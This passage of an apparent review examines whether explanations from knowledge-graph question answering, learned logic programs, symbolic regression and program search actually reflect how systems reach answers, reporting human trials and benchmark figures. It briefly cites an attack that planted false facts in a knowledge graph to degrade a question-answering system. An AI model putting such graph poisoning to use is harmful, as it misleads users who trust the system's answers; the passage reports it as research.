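An older paper, *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020), tested whether models need the facts in a graph to be true. It studied recommenders and question-answering models that use a graph and can highlight the parts they gave most attention to. The researchers trained each model on the correct graph, froze the model, altered every edge in the graph and tested the model again. One alteration swapped relations between edges, which might connect Alien to Ridley Scott by "has genre". Others chose the least plausible relation for each edge, reconnected edges to unrelated entities, or deleted all but ten edges.

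The film columns below show how reliably the model scored a film the user chose above one the user did not, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other columns show the percentage of questions that a model called MHGRN answered correctly in two question sets.

| Graph at test time | Films, KGCN | Films, RippleNet | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 91.3 | 91.3 | 62.0 | 53.4 |
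| Original | 96.6 | 97.5 | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Relations swapped | 96.6 | 97.5 | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| Least plausible relations | 96.5 | 97.5 | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| Edges reconnected | 96.2 | 93.4 | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 90.4 | 90.2 | 67.6 | 51.0 |

The film recommenders needed edges, but the names of the relations hardly mattered. If Maya's recommendation came from such a model, replacing "directed by" with "has genre" would have little effect on the score but would make the explanation nonsense. RippleNet depended on which entities the edges connected, but KGCN hardly did, and it still scored 96.2 when the researchers gave every entity random neighbors.

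On OpenBookQA, MHGRN did almost as well with ten edges as with the full graph. When the researchers replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, MHGRN still got 66.4% right, compared with 62.0% for the model without a graph. So most of the graph's apparent benefit did not come from facts the model consulted while answering. On CommonsenseQA, however, these alterations removed the whole benefit. Even there, a program trained to choose harmful-looking replacements that preserved accuracy kept it at 55.5%.

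Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the highest-scoring paths for questions that the model had answered correctly. On OpenBookQA, paths from the original graph scored 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from an altered graph scored 0.10. The raters agreed only slightly, so the small difference isn't meaningful, but neither kind of path was much help.

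The experiment altered the whole graph and measured average performance, so it does not show whether any particular path mattered. The models were also much weaker than current language models, which have memorized far more facts and can use them to answer without the graph.

### Language models that answer from a graph

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses the example question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Earlier systems such as ToG and PoG let a language model explore the graph one step at a time and keep only a few entities at each step. If a system keeps three of the 97 winners, it can no longer find a director who worked only with the other 94. The model may then judge from memory which directors are American and wrongly include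 Tom Hooper, who is British. Every edge on the path from the Oscar to Hooper can be true, but the path doesn't include the false claim that decided the answer, that Hooper is American.

Liu and colleagues' system, CCoR, has the language model choose a chain of relations instead, from the award to its winners to their directors. A second chain checks nationality. The system runs both chains as one database query, which returns every director who fits. When the query succeeds, the chains accurately show how the system computed the answer, although the language model's reasons for choosing those relations remain hidden. If the query fails, CCoR uses the model's memory for the nationality alone or for the whole answer.

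Liu and colleagues measure how far answers come from the graph rather than the model's memory. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model completes a partial result from memory, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average score on CWQ, a set of complex questions, was 30.3% for ToG, 37.1% for PoG and 69.1% for CCoR. On the easier WebQSP questions, PoG averaged 63.3% and CCoR 90.4%. Without a graph, the model scored zero by definition but still answered WebQSP questions reasonably well, so a reader could not tell from accuracy alone which answers came from memory.

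This score records which part of the program produced the answer, so it directly tests whether the system used the knowledge graph. Other evidence is weaker. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge whether correct answers relied on the retrieved facts, and the best systems scored at least 0.9. But an answer from memory can also agree with the retrieved facts, so a judge that sees only the text cannot tell whether the system used them.

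Some systems look for a path after the model has suggested an answer. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) runs relation chains that a language model proposes, but it also retrieves the shortest paths from the entities in the question to the model's suggested answers. Such a path may help the model check its guess, but it does not explain how the model arrived at that guess.

### Removing the answer path

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), Canedo reports a removal test run in September 2026 on six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 125 questions came with facts from Wikidata, usually 50, that included the answer path, meaning the facts a correct database query would use. Canedo then replaced the supplied facts with those for an unrelated question. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how much the model's answer overlaps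 with the correct one.

| Facts in the prompt | Model must use only these facts | Model may use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The 0.299 figure comes from a slightly different instruction (to answer as well as the model could), so small differences in that column may be due to the wording.

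The models' answers depended on the supplied facts, and specifically on the answer path, since replacing all the other facts with irrelevant ones changed the score by only 0.003. But when the models were allowed to use their own knowledge, they still got more than a third of the score without the path. This remainder came from memory, since models given the wrong facts scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

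A correct answer and a correct path are weak evidence that the model used the path if the question is about a famous film, but much stronger evidence if it is about a company's private records, which the model has never seen. A model told to use only the supplied facts mostly stops answering when the path is missing. This instruction makes its answers depend on the path, although the model may still use its memory to recognize the right answer among the facts.

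The models also had to list the facts they had used. On average, about 85% of the listed facts matched facts in the prompt. This check is a version of the first test, and it does not establish that the models used those facts. When Canedo made the models list their evidence before answering, the share of matching citations rose by 0.028, but the answer score fell by 0.021.

A developer can run the same test on a single answer by removing the cited path and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the developer should check whether other facts in the prompt also support it before presenting the path as the reason.

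### Wrong entities, missing facts and false facts

A path can pass all four tests and still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks who directed Crash, meaning the 2004 film by Paul Haggis. The system links the title to the 1996 film and answers "David Cronenberg". The edge exists and leads to the answer, the system used it, and removing it would change the output. The mistake happened earlier, in entity linking, which matches names in a question to entities in the graph. This is a grounding error like those of a neural front end, and it affects every later step because systems such as BYOKG-RAG start their path searches from the linked entities. If the system showed "Crash (1996)" instead of "Crash", the person could notice the mistake.

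Missing information causes other problems. Liu and colleagues note that some entities have no readable name. If Adrien Brody appears only as "m.0f4vbz", a language model choosing which actors to follow may skip the entry, and its answer will then omit the directors who worked with him. In Canedo's experiment, the extracts from Wikidata contained the full answer for 76 of 82 questions from one collection but only 16 of 43 from a harder one. When the answer is missing, a model has to leave the question unanswered, guess or rely on what it learned in training, and no path it shows can be the full reason for a correct answer.

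A graph can also contain false facts, and a system that follows its graph faithfully will repeat them. Canedo cites an attack by Zhao and colleagues that planted false facts in a graph and reduced the score of RoG, a question-answering system, from 70% to 38%. In Canedo's own experiment, the models did not signal that the substituted facts were wrong, although those facts were irrelevant rather than designed to deceive.

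The risk is different when a system builds its graph while answering, as in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025). If a language model wrote an edge from memory, finding that edge in the graph confirms only that the model wrote it. *Bounded Path Context* (2026), which keeps the paths behind its answers, recommends them for audits but warns that they do not guarantee factual correctness. An auditor can check each fact on a path against an outside source, but facts missing from the graph are harder to find because the path does not show that they are missing.

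## Whether people understand machine-learned logic programs

Unlike a knowledge-graph path, which explains a single answer, a logic program applies to every case of its kind, so someone who understands it can predict what a system will do with a new case. Since 2016, researchers at Imperial College London, the University of Bamberg and elsewhere have tested whether people can do this with logic programs of the kind that machines learn. Their experiments had no neural front end and all the symbols were correct, so any difficulty came from the program or its explanation.

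### How a machine learns a logic program

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning whose output is a logic program. The developer supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules that the learned program can use. The system searches for a program that, together with the background knowledge, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

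Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, use the example of finding the last letter of a word. The training examples pair "inductive" with e, "logic" with c and "programming" with g. The background knowledge defines three relations: "head" links a word to its first letter, "tail" links a word to what remains without that letter, and "empty" is true when no letters remain. From these, an ILP system can learn two rules. Written with descriptive names, and with ":-" meaning "if", they are:

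```
last(Word,Letter) :- tail(Word,Rest), empty(Rest), head(Word,Letter).
last(Word,Letter) :- tail(Word,Rest), last(Rest,Letter).
```

The first rule defines the last letter of a one-letter word as that letter. The second defines the last letter of a longer word as the last letter of what remains after dropping its first letter. For "cat", the second rule shortens the word to "at" and then to "t", and the first rule gives the answer. The second rule is recursive, meaning it uses the relation it defines, so two lines are enough for words of any length.

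Some ILP systems also invent predicates, which are relations that the developer did not supply. For example, a system called Metagol can drop the first four letters of a word by defining a relation "inv1" that drops two letters and using it twice. This makes the program shorter, but the reader has to work out what "inv1" means.

Cropper and colleagues write that people can easily read logic programs because logic is similar to natural language. They support this with a single experiment, in which all the participants had studied logic programming.

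### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) turned these criteria into an experiment.

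Most modern machine learning, including neural networks, meets only the weak criterion. ILP systems are designed to output programs, so they meet the strong one. A developer who calls a hybrid system transparent because its rules are readable is relying on the strong criterion, but only an experiment with people can show that the system meets the ultra-strong one.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define a measure for such experiments. They call the learned set of rules a theory and compare two groups on new cases:

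explanatory effect = (mean score of people shown an explanation of the learned theory) − (mean score of people who studied only the examples)

If the first group gets 60% of the new cases right and the second gets 70%, the effect is −10 percentage points, so the explanation did harm. This measure does not include participants' opinions of the explanation.

### Family relations without their names

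The first trial measured how well people could apply small programs, but did not yet compare them with people who had only examples. In April 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück for *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*. The analysis covers 78 students, who had all taken at least one course in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor" but each called the relation "p". For each program, the student answered seven questions, such as whether p(bill,bob) is true, and suggested a name for p.

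Some students saw familiar names such as "father", "mother" and "bill", while others saw "q1" and "q2" for the relations and two-letter strings for the people. Half of each student's programs had an extra predicate, "p1", meaning "parent", which reduces the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three.

Students scored higher with familiar names on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if names made no difference). The extra predicate did not generally help. It may have helped with the great-grandparent program among students who saw unfamiliar names and answered the questions before naming the relation (p = 0.09). The researchers never labelled the extra predicate "parent", so the trial does not show how much an invented predicate helps once it has a good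 name.

Students who worked out what a program defined scored much better on it:

| Program | Students who named it correctly (of 78) | Their mean score (of 7) | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program has at most four rules. The program is recursive, like the one for the last letter of a word. Recursion makes programs short and general, which suits a machine searching for them, but a reader has to keep track of a rule that refers to itself. But every student saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may explain part of the result.

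Students who understand a program will also find it easier to name, so the table doesn't prove that finding a name helps people apply the program. Telling students to name the relation before answering did not generally raise their scores. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College who knew Prolog well, 13 answered every question correctly, and unfamiliar names made no difference. But some of these students wrote names on their papers before answering, without being asked, presumably because they found a relation called "grandparent" easier to think about than one called "p".

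A name lets readers use what they already know instead of working through the rules, so they may miss small differences between the program and the familiar idea. Suppose an ILP system had learned the grandparent program without the rule for a father's mother. In the students' family tree, Mary is Harry's mother and Harry is Jo's father, so p(mary,jo) would be false under this program. A student who recognized p as "grandparent" would probably answer "true". The trial had no programs with such gaps, so a high score could come from either recognizing a familiar relation or following the program.

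### A rule that students could not find for themselves

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, so that students could not rely on what they knew about families. Metagol learned four rules for a relation called "exothermic" from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 Osnabrück undergraduates with a good background in Prolog.

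One group of 22 students studied the examples, and 13 of them tried to write the rules. The group then answered seven questions about new cases, saw Metagol's rules, and answered a similar set of questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and answered the questions. Only one of the 13 students who tried to write the rules succeeded, and the researchers left this student out of the following scores.

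| Group | What the students had seen | Mean score (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First | Examples, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 |
| Second | Metagol's rules, no attempt to find them | 4.33 |

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The improvement within the first group could partly come from practice, so the fairer comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, which gives an explanatory effect of about 37 percentage points.

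The low starting score exaggerates the benefit. If the questions had the same format as in the family trial, five were true-or-false and two had four possible answers, so a student who guessed every time would get 3 right on average (5 × ½ + 2 × ¼). Students who had seen only the examples scored below this, probably because they often chose "don't know". Students who had seen the rules got between 1.3 and 2.2 more answers right than expected from guessing.

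The result is still clearly positive, and Metagol found a rule that almost none of the students could find. But students trained in Prolog got 25% to 38% of the questions wrong after seeing a complete, correct, four-rule program. Untrained people reading a longer program would probably do no better.

### Two programs for noughts and crosses

Ai and colleagues then used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to look for harm as well as benefit. They compared the programs learned by two ILP systems, MIGO and MIPlain. MIGO has relations for making a legal move and for recognizing a finished game. MIPlain has one more, "number of pairs", which counts the lines where a player has two marks and the third square is empty.

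The two programs describe a two-move win differently. In MIGO's program, the player looks for a move after which the opponent cannot win immediately and cannot stop the player from winning next turn. In MIPlain's, the player looks for a move that gives the player exactly two pairs and leaves the opponent with none.

Suppose X has the top-left and bottom-right corners, O has the centre and the top-right corner, and X is considering bottom-left. MIGO's and MIPlain's rules both recommend this move, but MIPlain's takes far less work to apply. With MIGO's rule, X has to imagine O playing in each of the four remaining squares, check that none of these moves wins, and find a winning answer to each. With MIPlain's, X only has to look at the board after the move and see that X has two pairs, in the left column and the bottom row, and that O has none, because the move has blocked the diagonal.

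The most useful symbol in the more readable program, the idea of a pair, came from the researchers, who gave it to MIPlain as background knowledge and also taught it to the participants. MIPlain itself learned how many pairs each player should have.

MIPlain's program is harder to follow for a three-move win. The player makes a move that creates exactly one pair, the opponent blocks it, and the resulting board must offer the player a two-move win. Writing this out in full takes seven rules, and the player has to imagine several boards in sequence.

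### The Island Game trial

Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, while the explanations overwhelmed younger school students. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

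Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then took a test on rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why, which the researchers had adapted by hand from MIPlain's program. Nobody saw an explanation based on MIGO's program, so the comparison between the two programs is theoretical.

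The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were close to average. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better after training than the group without (p = 0.028). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, the groups started at the same level, but the group with explanations got worse after training (p = 0.005).

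The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances of finding a difference by luck, so a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the evidence for harm meets this stricter threshold. A separate sample of students adds almost no evidence, because only two people in the analysis had no explanations.

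Some participants also described their strategies in writing. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers from online participants who had seen explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. The difference was larger among students (9 of 23 compared with 1 of 9), but their answers came from only 13 people. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of how to win in three moves.

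The explanations of three-move wins were correct, and each concerned a particular board. Seeing the reasons for individual moves did not teach people to find such moves themselves.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call the cognitive window, which sets two limits on a useful explanation. The first concerns the complexity of the theory. They treat a human learner as someone searching through possible programs, and count how many there are:

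number of possible programs = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates, and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so the formula reduces to 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. If there are more possible programs than a group of people can search, the explanation should do harm, because people will learn only part of the strategy.

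The researchers estimated this limit from the written answers. They put it at two rules for the online participants, who rarely described more than two of the conditions, and at four for the students. The seven-rule program for three-move wins exceeds both limits, which is consistent with the harm, but the limits come from the same experiment they are meant to explain. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group and use it to predict the results in another. The number of possible programs adds little here because it rises and falls with the number of rules. A simpler theory, that people forget parts of long explanations, would make the same prediction.

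The second limit concerns the memory needed to carry out the program. The researchers add up the symbols in every statement that a person would have to consider. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, one for the board itself and one for each square. Working out a single move costs 34:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: which board can follow this one? | 12 |
| The answer: this board, followed by that one | 21 |
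| Success | 1 |

An explanation should help only if the learned program takes less work to carry out than a program using the fewest basic relations, which for this game is MIGO's. MIPlain's program takes less work for two-move and three-move wins because counting pairs replaces much of the looking ahead. For one-move wins the programs are the same, which would explain why explanations made no difference there.

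This way of counting treats a board as equally demanding for every player. An experienced player who recognizes a double threat at a glance doesn't need to remember nine separate squares. The measure may rank two programs correctly for beginners, but it can't be used to predict which program a particular expert will find easy.

### Learning to sort fruit

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial of whether explanations help people learn a procedure and whether the order of lessons matters. The researchers taught people to arrange fruit by weight using a balance scale. The lessons covered merging two sorted rows into one and sorting a whole row. An ILP system learned a three-rule program for merging, which the researchers used to write explanations. They recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of 79 whose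 scores on a reasoning test were near the average.

The study had four groups of about 20 people. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first, and one group in each pair saw explanations of merging. Test scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely a participant's order matched the correct one. Explanations had no significant effect on scores for either merging or sorting, but people who learned merging first scored higher on sorting than those who learned sorting first (p = 0.001).

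The researchers attribute this to building a complex skill from a simpler one. However, everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had a lesson on merging between their sorting practice and the test. The researchers acknowledge that this timing may have influenced the result.

They had predicted that explanations would not improve merging, because the learned program was already the simplest available and so lay outside the cognitive window. The result agrees with this prediction, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

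Ai and colleagues also compared the participants' weighings with 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, 7 of 20 people used something like quicksort during training, and 13 did in the test. Quicksort is an efficient method that splits a row into lighter and heavier items. The group's answers that resembled quicksort scored 0.83 on average, and its other answers scored 0.73. The researchers conclude that explanations helped people adopt a better strategy.

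Results from the other groups cast doubt on this. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, answers that resembled merge sort, another efficient method, scored 0.87 and the rest scored 0.83, so even the rest did about as well as the best answers from the group with explanations. Among people who learned sorting first without explanations, the number using insertion sort, which places one item at a time, rose from 7 to 18 out of 19, and these answers scored 0.88 compared with 0.64 for the others. People evidently improve their methods with practice, and the trial provides little evidence that explanations caused the improvement.

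### Explanations written by language models

In these game and sorting trials, researchers turned the learned programs into explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new topic. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). An ILP system learned to choose the best test for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code described the learned program in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation.

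The best test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If a test splits the possible faults into two groups, and p is the smaller group's share, the expected information in bits is

information = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while a test that splits them into one and seven provides about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored participants' choices of test by the information they provided, scaled so that the best available test always got 1.

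Three language models rated the automated system's explanations higher than those from a single model and higher than the hand-made explanations from the Island Game and sorting trials. Researchers then reviewed the highest-rated quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

The trial had 150 participants, and the researchers excluded six who took too long. Of the rest, 40 studied without explanations, 62 saw the automated explanations, and 42 saw short ones written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits, then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The judges' ratings did not predict whether an explanation would help people.

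The short explanations did not help the participants as a whole either. The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this subgroup, people with expert explanations did better on circuits than those without explanations (p = 0.046) and those with automated ones (p = 0.038). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and they tried several ways of dividing the participants, so a new trial is needed to confirm the result.

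Ai and colleagues think the automated explanations were too complex for the task. In the final lesson, the experts told people in 38 words to compare the two groups each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The automated version took about 300 words and named four tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

Length may not be the only problem, because the automated explanation for the second lesson appears to be wrong for some circuits. Suppose gates 1 and 2 feed gate 3, which needs power from both to light a bulb. The bulb is off, and exactly one gate is faulty. If supplying power to the cable between gates 1 and 3 turns the bulb on, gate 1 must be faulty, so gates 2 and 3 work. Under the automated explanation, a gate counts as certainly working only if it gets all its power from the test point. Gate 3 also gets power from gate 2,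 so people who followed this rule would still suspect it. The experts' version correctly separates gate 1 from the other two.

The researchers had checked this explanation and considered it correct, which suggests that a fluent description of a program can easily hide an error. They report that the judges made a similar mistake, giving scores of 6, 8 and 9 to an explanation that the researchers rejected and whose method does not work for circuits in general. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, but their explanations would still need to be tested on people, since the judges rated accuracy and helpfulness and did not measure what anyone learned.

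### Other readers and larger programs

Only the two Osnabrück trials asked people to read logic programs, and all of their participants had studied Prolog. In the later trials, people saw text and pictures based on the programs. The later results depend on the quality of these explanations as well as on the programs, so they are not direct evidence about whether untrained people can read rules.

The problems were also much simpler than most real ones. The largest program participants had to read had eight rules, and the games and puzzles had clear goals and no unreliable data. Even the circuits, which the researchers based on the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, appeared to participants as gates and bulbs. Evidence from chess, a harder subject, is less encouraging. Ai and colleagues recount in their Island Game paper that early researchers trained decision trees to classify chess endgames,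 using board features that people had carefully chosen. The trees were still so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. A later ILP system for chess limited each definition to about seven rules because that is a common estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

Scientists have used ILP on real problems for decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes its use in 1992 to model how variants of the drug trimethoprim bind to an enzyme. It also describes Adam, a robot scientist that represented yeast biology and its own competing hypotheses in logic, then chose and carried out experiments to decide between them. Unlike the students in the invented chemistry trial, a chemist or biologist has the background to recognize what such rules refer to. But the rules describe relationships nobody knew before, so an expert cannot rely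 on recognizing a familiar idea like "grandparent". A trial with such experts could give one group of chemists the learned rules and another only the data, then ask both to predict how new molecules will bind.

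## How readable machine-discovered formulas, programs and proofs are

A chemist predicting how strongly a molecule binds would usually prefer a formula to a logic program. Symbolic regression is machine learning that produces formulas. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that someone has already chosen, such as the slope of a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula's form. The developer supplies data and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, division and cosine. A typical program starts with many random formulas and repeatedly changes them, for example by replacing addition with multiplication or swapping parts between two formulas. It fits the constants in each new formula and keeps the best ones.

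If nothing limits their length, the formulas tend to acquire extra terms that fit the noise in the data. Most programs therefore track both error and length, counting every operation, variable and constant. They report the most accurate formula they found at each length, and someone has to choose one. PySR, a widely used program that Miles Cranmer describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), helps by scoring each formula against the next shorter one:

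score = ln(shorter formula's error / this formula's error) / (number of added symbols).

### A short formula and a long one

A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a swing when it swings further. Let θ be its largest angle from the vertical, in radians, and R its period divided by the period of a very small swing. Two approximate formulas for R are

short: R = 1 / √cos(θ/2)

long: R = 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072.

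| Largest angle | True R | Short formula | Long formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.0175 | 1.0174 |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 1.0746 | 1.0728 |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 1.1892 | 1.1760 |

The short formula has 7 symbols and the long one has 15. On these three angles, the short formula scores clearly higher under PySR's rule. It has six more symbols than the constant formula R = 1 and reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about 470, which gives a score of about 1.0. The long formula adds eight more symbols and reduces the error by a further factor of about 4, which gives a score of only 0.2.

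For many purposes the long formula is easier to read. Its main correction is θ²/16, so a reader can see that doubling a small swing makes the correction four times as large. Seeing this in the short formula requires knowing how a cosine behaves near zero and how the root and the division change the result. But the short formula shows more clearly that the period grows without limit as the pendulum approaches the upright position, because the cosine approaches zero. The long formula is badly wrong there, giving an R of about 2. Which formula is more readable therefore depends on what the reader wants to know, which a symbol count doesn't measure. A symbol count also rates a sum of twelve prices as harder to read than three nested functions, although the sum is easier to follow.

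### Readability scores learned from people

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to replace length with something closer to human difficulty. They surveyed people on how well they could calculate a formula's value and recognize its properties, then fitted a simple model to the answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2·L − 0.5·N − 3.4·F − 4.5·C,

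where L is the length, N the number of operations, F the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and C the number of times one such operation acts directly on another. A higher score means an easier formula.

The short pendulum formula has L = 7, N = 4, F = 2 and C = 1, so it scores 64.4. With its powers written out as multiplications, the long formula has L = 19 and N = 9 but no functions beyond arithmetic, and it scores 70.8. The learned score therefore ranks the long formula as more readable, whereas length alone would favor the short one. Each extra function lowers the score as much as 17 extra symbols would, in addition to the deduction for counting it as an operation.

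When the researchers used this score instead of length in the search, the formulas were at least as accurate for the same level of trade-off. The researchers also call them "arguably more interpretable", based on their own reading.

A single readability score for everyone is crude, since a physicist reads a cosine more easily than most people do. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (2021), Virgolin and colleagues let each user guide the search. The program occasionally showed the user two formulas and asked which was less complex, and a small neural network learned that person's standard from the answers. Among 61 participants, the learned standards could differ a great deal, and people tended to prefer the formulas found this way to those found by limiting size. These preferences do not establish that people could use the formulas better on new cases, which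 is what the trials with logic programs measured.

### Formulas distilled from a neural network

Researchers can also fit a formula to a trained network's outputs instead of to the original data, which gives a readable account of what the network learned. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to networks that predict how particles move. One small network computes a few numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles, and another turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. Training penalizes long messages. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on each small network separately, which is much easier than finding one formula for the whole.

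In simulations with known forces, the messages were combinations of the true force components. For instance, one number in a message might be 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 0.8 times the vertical force. A researcher who labelled that number "horizontal force" would have been wrong, even though the network's predictions were excellent.

The same paper reports a formula for how densely dark matter clusters, based on the matter nearby. The researchers kept the densest regions out of training and compared the network's average error with the formula's:

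| | Training data | Regions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula distilled from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula is clearly more accurate than the network where the network had no training data. That large a difference is only possible if the two often disagree there, so the formula is a poor description of the network, even though it is a better theory of dark matter. On the training data, the network was more accurate, so it had learned something that the formula leaves out.

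Which cases a formula leaves out can matter more than how many. Suppose a network recommends drug doses for 1,000 patients and halves the dose for the 10 who have kidney failure. A formula based on weight alone could match the network for the other 990, an agreement of 99%, yet leave out the exception that a doctor most needs to know about. If a hospital used the formula itself to set doses, its fidelity to the network would no longer matter, but the hospital would overdose the 10 patients with kidney failure.

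A correct formula can also contain symbols whose values the data don't determine. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on about thirty years of the orbits of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravity. The masses were not in the data, so the network had to learn them. But orbits determine only the product of each mass and the gravitational constant. Doubling every mass and halving the constant would leave the orbits unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because physicists know about it and can measure the constant in a laboratory.

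### Programs that people learned from

Language models have made it practical to search for whole programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, a system that gives a language model some of the best programs found so far and asks for a better one. An evaluator runs each new program and scores its result. Good programs join the pool that supplies later prompts, and the cycle repeats up to millions of times.

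FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2 and no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 lists until FunSearch found one with 512. The researchers wrote the main loop, which goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. The language model wrote only the short function that assigns the priorities.

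A table of 512 lists would have proved the same result, but a mathematician could learn much less from it. In a related problem, the researchers read a discovered program and noticed that it divided the positions into four groups of three and treated those within each group as interchangeable. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry, which made larger cases manageable and improved the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. The researchers got an idea from the program that they could use elsewhere, which is better evidence that people could understand it than a low line count.

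AlphaEvolve, from Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), extends the method from one short function to whole files with hundreds of lines. Some of its results are still very easy to read. In *AlphaEvolve*, the researchers report a function for choosing which machine in a Google data centre should run a job. Let c be the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processing capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. The function is

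score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and scores −3.25. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the function avoids using up a machine's processors while its memory sits idle. Google preferred this function to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Even so, the published code calls c and m "residuals", a word for what is left over, when they are the shares that the job would use.

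Other AlphaEvolve results are harder to learn from. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. For this, it wrote a numerical search program that outputs a large table of coefficients. Anyone can verify the table by multiplying it out, but the program shows only how the search ran, not why 48 multiplications are enough.

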